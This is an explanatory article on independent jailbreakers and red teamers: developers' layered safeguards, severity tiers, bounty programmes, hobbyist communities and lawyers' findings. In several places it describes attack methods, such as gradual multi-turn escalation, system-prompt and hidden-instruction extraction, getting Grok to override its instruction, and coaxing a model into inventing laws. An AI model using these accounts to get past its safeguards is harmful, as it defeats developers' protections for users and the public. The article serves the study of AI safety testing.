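# Lawyers and independent amateurs who find jailbreaks of language models

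## What is a jailbreak, and who is supposed to find them?

A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers. Some jailbreaks involve purpose-built software, but many consist of ordinary sentences that any customer could type into the chatbot.

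Developers look for these weaknesses through red teaming, attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Yet some of the best-known people in the field are neither machine-learning researchers nor professional hackers. One is a technology lawyer, another trained in psychology, and several are hobbyists or known only by a pseudonym. They are independent testers, people who look for jailbreaks, paid or unpaid, but who are not employed by the developer to do it.

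### The layers a jailbreak has to pass

The oldest layer is safety training. A developer first trains a model on a large body of text to predict the next word, then trains it further on human judgements of which answers are better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes both stages, and OpenAI used the second to teach GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. This training produces a strong tendency to refuse, not a fixed rule, and rewording a request can be enough to weaken that tendency.

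Newer models have more safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, listed four for its model Claude Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-step classifier for computer attacks. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The two results together determine whether it is blocked. If it is, an older, weaker model answers instead on most of Anthropic's products. A jailbreak's wording therefore has to get past both the safety training and the classifier.

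Anthropic's monitoring looks back over patterns of use, so the company may still notice a jailbreak days after it worked. Access controls determine who gets which version of the model. Anthropic offers a version of the model underlying Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, but only to organisations it has vetted.

A classifier strict enough to miss little also blocks a good deal of innocent work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with November's Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and maintained that the protection was as strong. No developer expects the layers to be perfect. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts.

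### What a jailbreak is not

People often use "jailbreak" to cover prompt injection as well. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer's safeguards, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim, for example after asking an assistant to summarise a page that a stranger has tampered with. Anthropic tests for the two separately.

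The other practice is extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, which users normally cannot see. Getting a chatbot to recite these instructions can take ingenuity, and it reveals how a company wants its product to behave, but it doesn't give users access to anything dangerous. Anthropic puts the practice outside the scope of its safeguards and publishes its own system prompts.

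### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. The clearest account of these differences is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June after a reported bypass had led the US government to restrict the model.

Anthropic sets its classifier to block some computer security requests that are probably harmless, as well as harmful ones. It calls the range of probably harmless requests it blocks a safety margin, and made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak gets a blocked request through, but the user gains little because the request fell within the margin or, at worst, in the ambiguous territory just beyond it.

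A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour that Anthropic does want to block. The company rates most of these as low to moderate in severity, since an attacker who wants another behaviour has to start again. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours. Developers fear this kind most because a serious computer attack takes many steps, and one universal jailbreak covers all of them.

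A "narrow" jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else, whether or not that behaviour is harmful, while a "minor" one enables little harm. "Universal" is always relative to some class of requests. In the rules of the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic's prize scheme for biological risks, a universal jailbreak is a technique that works across a set of harmful biology questions. In Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, it is one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. A method could presumably meet one definition and fail the other.

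At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far minor and believed that nobody had found a universal one. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and there was no agreed standard for grading jailbreaks. The industry is still drafting one. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a proposed rating scale that is open for comment until 21 December.

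### The first team of chosen experts

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to attack GPT-4, about seven months before the public could use it. More than 50 experts took part, and the exercise became an early example for the rest of the industry. OpenAI listed subjects that worried it, including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, economics, education, healthcare and law, and approached researchers and professionals who had worked on them. The recruits tested early versions of the model, some with very few safeguards, and reported what they could make it do. OpenAI then changed the model and had them try again.

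For *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* article, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. Each had worked 10 to 40 hours over several months, and most had earned about $100 an hour. They included a professor of chemical engineering, a community-college English teacher, the co-founder of a video-editing company and Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer who was the only African tester. Most lived in the United States or Europe.

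What the team found depended partly on who was on it. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it invented names, numbers and events more often in Farsi. A team without a Farsi speaker would have missed this, and this team may have missed other problems in languages that none of its members spoke.

OpenAI chose testers for their previous research or experience, and acknowledged in the system card that this favoured people with a good deal of higher education or industry experience. The testers also tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought the selection had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding testers probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

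The next big exercise was broader. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. This partly addresses the point about geography. It does less to address the point about education, since recruiting speakers of more languages does not by itself bring in people without degrees.

A footnote in the GPT-4 card suggests that OpenAI's subject experts also lacked skill in handling language models. They had found it hard to get revealing behaviour out of the raw model, which had been through only the first stage of training, so OpenAI did not use it as its point of comparison. OpenAI had recruited mainly for knowledge of subjects such as chemical weapons, which is a different skill from handling a language model. Anthropic's draft severity scale now scores the two kinds of expertise separately.

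### Who does the job now

Most of the testing happens inside the companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that most of that model's evaluations were done in-house, and much of the in-house attacking is now automated. To test Fable 5, the company used another Claude model with its refusals removed as the attacker. The attacker had up to 400 turns at each task and could rewind the conversation whenever the classifier blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyberattack test tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, two earlier models with lighter protection.

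Trajectory Labs, one of three contracted firms that Anthropic named for Fable 5, found a way to complete one serious task and needed five days to adapt it to the final version of the safeguards. Another, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a single task and failed. The firms mostly attacked the older Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards, so their results are only indirect evidence about Fable 5.

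Governments also test for jailbreaks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them in June. The UK AI Security Institute had access before launch, and its staff needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about computer attacks, even though Anthropic called the safeguards the strongest it had ever applied to a model. With roughly two more days, they could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but they could not reliably complete a long task. The institute warned against using those times to measure the strength of the safeguards, because it was still adapting its methods.

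The remaining official route is the bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. It comes closest to letting anyone try, but it can still restrict who takes part and what they publish. Anthropic's biology programme pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Applicants it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not publish their findings without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the flaw. Security researchers are more used to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after giving it time to respond. People who test outside any programme have to hope for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban those who test a system in good faith.

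The bounty for Fable 5's protection against computer attacks had two tracks, both run with the testing company Gray Swan. Entrants to the public track attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar defences. Only entrants to the private track, who had to pass a verification check, could attack Fable 5 itself. Anthropic acknowledged that the check had limited the number of attempts. Unlike Anthropic's own automated attacker, participants could not rewind a conversation after a block.

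### One word for many activities

All of this is called red teaming, and the main complaint about the term is that it covers too many different activities. In the 2023 GPT-4 system card, OpenAI said it was looking for clearer terminology, partly to avoid giving "false assurances". A year later, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six red-teaming exercises, including GPT-4's, and surveyed 104 research papers for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, how to do it, what to report afterwards or who should take part.

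The six exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some teams were hand-picked experts, others were paid crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, and some were other language models. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers spent only 30 to 50 minutes on a task, so some kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce and left the harder kinds unexamined. All six exercises revealed problems, but only half led to any public examples of them, and none led to a decision to hold the model back.

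A company that says it has red-teamed a model has therefore told the public very little, and Feffer and colleagues argue that citing red-teaming in answer to every safety concern verges on theatre. They still see some value in the work, since in all six cases the testers brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Some of the criticism is also out of date, at least for Anthropic, whose 2026 system cards give the hours spent, the number of attempts and reasons to doubt the results. The disagreement over who should do the testing is less dated.

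None of the six exercises in their survey gave a crowd open-ended instructions and generous resources. Only the experts, who came from a smaller pool, had that time and freedom. But a similar crowd already existed outside the companies. Its members chose their own targets and could spend as many evenings on them as they liked, and nobody had selected them for their degrees or anything else.

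## Who are the independent people who specialise in breaking models?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people soon posted screenshots of it breaking its rules. The most detailed study of these people is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), for which Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. During the video calls, they invited interviewees to share their screens and attack a model, because people can often demonstrate a skill they struggle to describe.

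Most of the interviewees' job titles came from software or research, and their employers included Microsoft and Google. The group also included an artist, a game designer, someone who was unemployed and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. None of the job titles was lawyer or psychologist. Although the interviewees weren't selected for their education, half of the 28 had a postgraduate degree, including eight with a doctorate. Two had no education beyond high school, and one had dropped out of community college. A few attacked models as their job on company teams, so not all 28 were independent testers.

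Nearly all of them were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. The researchers suggest that women may be less drawn to tinkering with technology, as some earlier research has found. That might explain why they came across so few women, but not why eight of the twelve people didn't take part.

### Why they do it

Most of the 28 participants broke models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one told the researchers. Another would wonder idly whether a model would do something, then realise an hour or two had passed. A former improv performer considered it all play, from getting something odd out of the model to posting it and bantering with people who replied.

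Many were also worried. One interviewee wanted to challenge the idea that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had the technology under control, and hoped to show people how quickly a clever opponent could get past the safeguards. The same person cared little whether a chatbot would say racist things, but cared whether a company could stop its model from doing something when it tried to. For someone who thinks this way, a silly jailbreak can be as informative as an alarming one, which may be why so many of the early examples look frivolous.

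Ambition was also a motive. Many interviewees mentioned the credit they got online for a good find, and one said that 100,000 people had seen a single post. Another, asked about outside motives, apologised for giving a banal answer and said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

Inie and colleagues used these interviews to build a grounded theory, an account that researchers develop from their material instead of using the material to test a hypothesis. They marked more than 2,000 passages, sorted them under 265 labels, and grouped the labels until a structure appeared. In it, motives and goals lead people to try to break models, and people respond with strategies for doing so. What the community shares and how well people keep track of what they have tried both shape those strategies.

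The central definition of the activity has five parts. People do it to find a model's limits, without malice and by hand. They rely on one another's discoveries, and they have an "alchemist mindset", mixing things to see what happens with little theory of why it works.

Two of those five parts depend heavily on who was in the sample. The researchers chose to study people who work by hand, which excluded automated attacks. They also looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. The interviews are good evidence that a friendly community existed, but they don't show what share of the people who jailbreak models belong to it. One of the interviewees also joined the team that analysed the transcripts, which gave the team inside knowledge but made it somewhat less detached.

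### What they think the skill is

The interviewees had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and only two jailbreaking, while others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". They most often compared the model to a fortress, with guards to get past and walls to get around. The next most common comparison was to an object that they could push in some direction or back into a corner.

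Several attributed their success to intuition. One described making "snap judgments" about what would work on a given model, based on long experience of what it could and couldn't do. Another objected to the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool does before they pick it up, and said he had more of a "pile of powders and potions". Inie and colleagues sorted these methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Some require knowledge of code, but many rely on persuasion, storytelling or role play.

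A single attempt usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Most people kept no orderly record of their prompts or the answers, and many felt guilty about it. Developers were blocking particular methods from week to week during the interviews, so old prompts would soon have become less useful. A feel for how models respond probably lasts longer, since Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques went out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them.

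Intuition is the successful jailbreakers' own explanation for their skill, and people who are good at something often can't say why. Those who failed and gave up might have described the same hunches. Without a comparison group, the interviews can't show whether success came from a gift for language, patience, or the many hours that some of these people had already put in.

### The researchers next door

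Academic researchers also attack models, but they see the job rather differently. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse datasets of attack prompts, which researchers run against a model to see how often it fails. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students.

Twenty of them treated the work as a search problem. The number of possible prompts is effectively endless, so they try as wide a range as possible, and the usual score is the share of attacks that succeed. Nineteen studied only single messages, while the independents often broke a model gradually over several turns of conversation. Much of the independents' skill is in rewriting prompts. One person trained in machine learning said he neither disliked nor was keen on work that was all about rewriting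 prompts, and felt it "does not contribute much in terms of technology".

The two groups are still connected. One of the 22, an entrepreneur in India, became interested after seeing Reddit users share their conversations with ChatGPT. Another collected forum posts in which anonymous users swapped ways to "tame" a chatbot, and a third ran jailbreaking contests, one of which produced more than two million conversations. These researchers use the crowd partly as a source of data. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science, although some thought it would help.

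Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found candidates through public datasets and papers and invited them in order of downloads and citations, which explains much of the uniformity. A skilled jailbreaker who had never published a dataset had no chance of an invitation. Inie and colleagues were similarly unlikely to meet one who never posted.

### Pliny, and some less mysterious figures

Pliny the Liberator is a pseudonym, so the person behind it can't be classified by occupation. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the published notes to a podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, the hosts altered both voices to protect their identities. However, Pliny has made a collection of jailbreak templates public and belongs to BT6, a collective with a public website.

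Most of the remaining information comes from Pliny and John V themselves, retold by admiring hosts. According to the notes, Pliny has jailbroken every frontier model, leads BT6, a group of 28 members vetted for skill and integrity, and has turned down corporate work. The claim about frontier models is hard to assess without knowing what counts as a jailbreak. A single forbidden answer might be enough, and under Anthropic's grading that could be a minor jailbreak, far short of a universal one.

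Pliny calls the work "liberation". Many of the people interviewed in 2022 worried that the safeguards were too weak, but Pliny and John V object to the safeguards themselves, which they regard as theatre that makes models less capable and nobody safer. They would rather put the effort into the systems around a model and into the physical world. They also want the data from attacks to be public, which is one reason Pliny sat out a $30,000 challenge from Anthropic. He also complained about software bugs and the judging. A company that requires testers to sign non-disclosure agreements will have trouble recruiting people like this, however much it pays.

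But Pliny describes the skill in strikingly similar terms to the earlier interviewees, despite their very different politics. The notes put jailbreaking at 99% intuition and "bonding" with the model, though nobody could measure that percentage.

Other well-known testers use their own names, and their careers are easier to trace. Valen Tagliabue has a background in psychology and won at HackAPrompt, a global contest in attacking language models, though one win isn't enough evidence that psychology helps. David McCarthy ran a large Reddit forum and now teaches. Joey Melo came from security testing, the field closest to breaking models, and a contest win led to a job for him.

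Kameron Bettridge is much less of a public figure, and perhaps more typical of the people who enter contests. *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*, a 2026 Forbes article, profiled him as a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment. In almost a year, he had entered more than 1,000 challenges on the Arena, Gray Swan's online contest platform. He told the magazine that he had never fully supported AI and had started for fun: "So just seeing the model fail was a funny thing to me sometimes." He grew more serious about the work as he saw what people could do with strong models.

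### How many there are, and who never shows up

Nobody knows how many people do this. In the winter of 2022, someone interviewed by Inie and colleagues put the active core at a dozen or so Twitter users. Figures for the Arena are now in the thousands, but they differ. Forbes gives about 15,000 and calls them security professionals. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, gives the same total but says it comes from participation in the Arena's chat channel, and he calls the members citizen red teamers. Gray Swan claims more than 23,000 on its website, in *Research-First AI Security*. John V's chat community has about 40,000 members, according to the podcast notes. Joining a chat channel takes a few seconds, so none of these is a count of people who can break a model.

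We can describe only the people who post publicly, win competitions or give interviews. Our sources don't cover people who find a jailbreak and quietly use it to write malware, or those who try for a month without success and give up. Most of what we know also comes from discussions in English. Journalists also prefer to write about people with unusual backgrounds, such as a cannabis-farm worker who outwits Google, than about software engineers.

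Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. We can't tell from this whether lawyers have an advantage without knowing how many entered and how the other lawyers did, and nobody seems to have published either.

### What it pays

Few people seem to make a living from jailbreaking alone. Bettridge earned $10,000 from his year on the Arena, or less than $10 for each challenge he entered. That isn't much for a well-paid software engineer, according to Forbes, and he kept his job. The experts OpenAI hired to test GPT-4 mostly earned about $100 an hour. Bettridge's hourly rate is unknown, but he would have had to average less than six minutes a challenge to match theirs.

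Jailbreaking contests may pay a few entrants well and most entrants nothing. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Split equally among 15,000 people, that would be $20 each, but contest prizes aren't split equally. Anthropic's offer of up to $35,000 for a universal biology jailbreak is also a gamble, since a tester can work for weeks and find nothing that qualifies.

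The better prospect is to use contests to get into steadier work. Melo did so, and the Arena now has something like a career path. Kahn reports that beginners can practise on easier challenges and earn training certificates to show employers, and that Gray Swan may invite the best performers to join its testing for clients. Gray Swan also runs private contests for the leading developers. Participants pass a vetting process and sign non-disclosure agreements that stop them from discussing what they find, but they may get to attack versions of a model without its safeguards, which the public Arena never offers.

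Gray Swan has also benefited from the arrangement. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translation of the Forbes report for readers in the Balkans, says the company has raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million. It uses data from the Arena to train an automated attacker called Shade and a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. Contestants are therefore helping to build software that does part of their job, and their prize money also pays for training data.

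The work is also already becoming less accessible to amateurs. The October contest involved prompt injection against AI agents, systems that browse the web and take actions for a user, rather than getting a chatbot to give a forbidden answer. Fredrikson told Kahn that such attacks take much more technical knowledge to set up, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. But he also said that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent without years and years of experience".

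Both statements could be true if beginners still need little technical skill while work at the top level has become more technical. But Fredrikson sells access to scarce testers and needs a steady supply of new ones, so each statement also suits his business. He said the Arena's membership hasn't fallen, though keeping people engaged had taken a lot of work.

### What the work does to people

Red teamers who get a model to produce something vile then have to read it. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had both done red teaming, wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 that it took "a deep emotional toll". *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), by Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, opens with that account and argues that the strain differs from that of content moderation. Moderators look at what other people have made, while red teamers repeatedly have to imagine the harm, play the person who wants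 it, coax it out of the model and write it up. Pendse and colleagues call this interactional labour.

They worry about moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people act against their own deeply held beliefs. They argue that it can happen even if nobody gets hurt in a conversation with a chatbot, and cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible, although giving shocks on a researcher's orders is different from tricking a chatbot for fun.

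Much of the direct evidence on red teamers comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 who moderated content, labelled data or attacked models for their jobs. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. One interviewee had to immerse themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. The study found that the better people were at getting a model to misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves.

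The survey results were milder than the interview accounts. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, and average sleep quality fell between fair and good. Most people in the survey were content moderators, so the nine red teamers may have fared worse or better than these averages. The red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful material, while most people in the survey spent 30 to 40. Pendse and colleagues cite this study and press accounts when they write that red teamers are experiencing "traumatic distress". Some clearly are distressed, but the evidence doesn't show how common this is.

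*I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared content moderators with other workers and found signs that moderation puts some people at greater risk of mental health problems. The paper warns that repeated exposure, pressure from employers and poor support could put red teamers at similar risk, but it did not study any.

All of this concerns people who have an employer, or at least someone in charge. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support such as therapy, although only five of the nine red teamers had used it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers get whatever support the organisers of an exercise choose to provide. A hobbyist working alone has no organiser. One employed tester also liked working from a prepared list of harmful prompts, because it allowed the thought "okay, I didn't come up with this". Independents who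 invent all their own prompts lack that smaller comfort too.

Yet independents have some protections that employees lack. They can stop whenever they like and avoid the worst subjects. Many can also talk freely about what they have seen, while for paid testers, Pendse and colleagues consider confidentiality agreements part of the problem. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly seemed to enjoy the hobby, though anyone who found it upsetting had probably quit before the interviews.

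The closest thing to a measurement outside the workplace comes from South Korea. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended regional universities, which many Koreans look down on. The participants used their own experience of discrimination to try to get language models to express that prejudice, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. The work left them with stress and more negative thoughts about their own group, but also with a stronger sense of agency, because they felt they were protecting others.

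Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so their participants were probably more resilient than a random group of volunteers. Each participant was paid $38 for a single session of two to two and a half hours. Some people on the Arena have been breaking models since 2024, and nobody has published a study of how it has affected them.

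## What have lawyers found, and does legal training help?

Wyatt Walls, who posts as lefthanddraft, is one of the best-known jailbreakers. On the social network Bluesky, Walls (2025) introduces himself as a "tech lawyer" who generates "plausible bullshit in 6 minute increments", a joke about the units in which many lawyers bill their time. The name may be a pseudonym, and his profession is self-reported. Much of the work he has published isn't jailbreaking.

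### Reading the instructions

Walls collects system prompts and shares them on GitHub. In May 2025 he posted a new copy of the one for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI seemed more eager to protect this prompt than the one for GPT-4o, and he wasn't sure why. He guessed that the company might want to hide the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He also thought it might want to prevent jailbreaks and other misuse, which are often easier for someone who knows the system prompt.

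Walls also went after less visible instructions. Anthropic sometimes adds a note about copyright to a user's message, and he got Claude Opus 4 to reveal it. The model treated the note as something Walls had written. In June he tried Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had stopped showing users the full chain of thought and was giving them a summary by a smaller model. Walls got the smaller model to reveal its instructions and the text it was supposed to summarize. He wrote that OpenAI threatened to suspend accounts for this sort of request, but that Google hadn't threatened him yet.

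Walls has continued this work since. The *'GPT-5' directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists a system prompt for GPT-5.2 from December 2025, with Walls and GPT-5.2 as joint authors. In 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, pointed readers to Walls's notes on Fable 5. The notes included the model's suggestion that Anthropic tone down a section on copyright, apparently in the system prompt. Mowshowitz agreed and thought the current approach was overkill.

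When someone tries to extract a model's system prompt, the model can make up a convincing one. Repeated extractions that match offer some protection against this. After Walls got ChatGPT to reveal the history and metadata it held on his use of the product, he warned that his method might work only because his past conversations often discussed extracting system prompts. Anyone who tried it from a clean account could get a different result.

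### The line about Musk and Trump

Walls's best-known find needs less caution because the developer confirmed it. In February 2025 he posted screenshots of instructions given to Grok 3, the new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This was embarrassing because Musk had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credited Walls with the screenshots. He also got Grok to ignore the instruction briefly and write an expletive-filled message to both men.

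Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, acknowledged that the instruction was real. He blamed a recent hire from OpenAI who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He took the episode as proof that the system worked. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked how anyone could change Grok's system prompt without a review.

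This was hardly a jailbreak. xAI let users read its prompts, so finding the line took attention more than ingenuity. Nolan credits "several X users" with spotting it, not Walls alone.

Walls's profession shows more clearly in how he interpreted the instruction, which he treated as a question of who controlled the chatbot and not just how it behaved. Musk was working for the US government at the time, so Walls argued that the instruction might raise a problem under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. He thought xAI could become a "propaganda arm of the U.S. government". The amendment generally restrains only the government, not private companies, so a challenger would have had to show that xAI was acting on the government's behalf. That would have been even harder if Babuschkin's account is true and one new employee made the change unprompted.

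Walls read another set of instructions in a similar way that July. The instructions, which seem to come from an xAI companion character, tell the model to play a jealous, codependent girlfriend who expects the user's undivided adoration. Walls called this a "very dark pattern". Regulators and designers use the term "dark pattern" for products that manipulate their customers. He joked that it was xAI's new strategy for selling subscriptions at $30 a month.

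### Long conversations

Walls also jailbreaks models. He wrote in May 2025 that many of his Claude jailbreaks rely on gradual escalation, which means moving a conversation towards a forbidden subject by degrees. He acknowledges that researchers at Microsoft had already published the technique. He found it still very effective against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of some help with o3, and he had used it in jailbreaking competitions, often together with other methods. He didn't specify in these posts what the Claude jailbreaks unlocked, so it's hard to judge how serious they were.

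The Microsoft researchers presented the technique as an attack. Walls thought it also showed, more broadly, how strongly the earlier part of a conversation shapes what a model does later. He cited research showing that models often take a few turns to start behaving in human-like ways, and he advised people to remember the technique whenever they see a long exchange with a chatbot. This is good advice for judging a startling screenshot, because the last answer may result more from the earlier messages than from anything peculiar about the model.

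The drift can happen without a person steering the conversation. Walls posted a conversation between two copies of GPT-4o that started from "Hi" and ended up in what he called "woo slop". He wrote that Claude models didn't do this, though he suspected that they would in some contexts.

In June 2025, Walls reported that Claude Opus 4 had recognised he was using the technique from the Microsoft paper on it, but easily accepted that this was no attack. The model wrote that it had reached a different position from the one its training would suggest, "but through reasoned argument, not through trickery".

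The exchange is better evidence that a technique can work on a model even when the model identifies it than that good arguments persuaded the model, although it is a single case. The first remark could be read as support for persuasion, but Walls had been steering the conversation that produced it. The exchange also makes the difference between arguing with a model and attacking it look small. Advocates are paid to lead people, by steps that each seem reasonable, to a position they didn't hold at the start, and a developer whose model ends up producing forbidden material won't much care whether the steps were sound.

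### Gollo and Losey

Boru Gollo worked at TripleOKlaw, a law firm in Nairobi, and had studied the opportunities for AI in Kenya. He told Murgia that GPT-4 would give biased or prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups of people, and that at one point it "acted like a white person talking to me". OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could still show bias.

Gollo's account doesn't suggest that he had to trick the model. In one respect that makes the failure worse, because a customer could get the same answer without trying. But it isn't obvious that being a lawyer helped him much in finding it. As the only African on the team, he was well placed to notice that tone whatever his job. Roya Pakzad, the human rights researcher who tested GPT-4 in Farsi, found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in later versions of the model.

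Ralph Losey, a lawyer, took part in a public contest to attack language models at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, in August 2023, and wrote about it at length. Each contestant had 50 minutes per turn, including time to read the challenges. Losey began with political misinformation and eventually got a chatbot to deny that Donald Trump had been indicted. This counted as a false statement, but the first indictment was only a few months old, and the model may have finished training before it happened.

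He then had fifteen minutes left for the legal challenge, which was to make a chatbot invent an American law or misstate a real one. The error had to be one that could be checked on Wikipedia. He failed and admitted he was embarrassed. Chatbots had made such mistakes many times in his legal practice, and he was confident that he could have gotten a chatbot to make one with more time.

Losey advised future contestants to "go with your expertise", though he had not fully done so himself. He also complained, fairly, that the organisers hid which model was which and made contestants use locked-down laptops, whereas real attackers study a system before they start. A computer science student from Stanford came first. Fifteen minutes with an unidentified model is too short a trial to show whether legal training helps.

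### The laws that didn't exist

A year later, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who claimed no legal training, won a prize at DEF CON with almost the same task. The 2024 contest used a single model, a version of OLMo from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and gave contestants its model card, a document that describes what a model is good at and how often it goes wrong. To win, contestants had to find flaws that the card didn't mention.

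If, according to the card, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, a contestant therefore had to show that the true rate was lower, which one bad answer could not do. The CSET researcher started with an ordinary jailbreak, which earned a bounty, but the organisers then added a harder tier that required hundreds of samples. After talking with one of the organisers, the researcher realised that the target was the card.

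The card didn't mention whether the model was suitable for legal advice. The researcher remembered a story about a lawyer who had got into trouble for using ChatGPT for legal research, and first tried to get the model to agree with common misconceptions about the law. It readily agreed, but somebody had to read every answer closely to tell whether it was wrong. The researcher then switched to laws that didn't exist. The model summarised an imaginary Nevada bill on AI and food handling, and supplied a bill number.

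The judges liked the first report, which had eight working prompts, but wanted 20. After the researcher added twelve more, the report won the grand prize for the best single submission, and the model card gained a warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice. The researcher credited the win to understanding what the contest meant by a flaw, knowing in general what language models get wrong, and having a sense of which errors could hurt people.

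Switching to imaginary laws was clever because it removed most of the need for legal knowledge. Anyone can see that a summary of a non-existent bill is false. It would be unfair to compare this result with Losey's failure, since the winning researcher had far more time, knew which model was under attack and faced one less advanced than GPT-4. But it shows that someone without a law degree can find a serious legal failure. The researcher still thought lawyers were necessary. According to the CSET account, a developer that wants its model to give legal advice, or to avoid giving it, will need a panel of lawyers to help design the tests and evaluate the answers.

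### What law firms sell as red teaming

Some law firms already offer something close to this. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that the global firm DLA Piper sells. The service tests whether a company's chatbot will give answers that could land the company in court or in trouble with a regulator.

The lawyers first work out which areas of law apply to the product and sort the risks into categories. A shopping assistant needs categories for consumer protection and product liability, but few or none for insurance. Specialists in each area then write questions meant to draw out a risky answer, and score the replies from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical). Another language model turns the successful questions into thousands of variants. To grade so many replies, the firm trains a further model on the lawyers' scores and written reasons, and the lawyers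 check a sample of its grades. If the lawyers disagree with the model's grades, the team revises the scoring and tries again.

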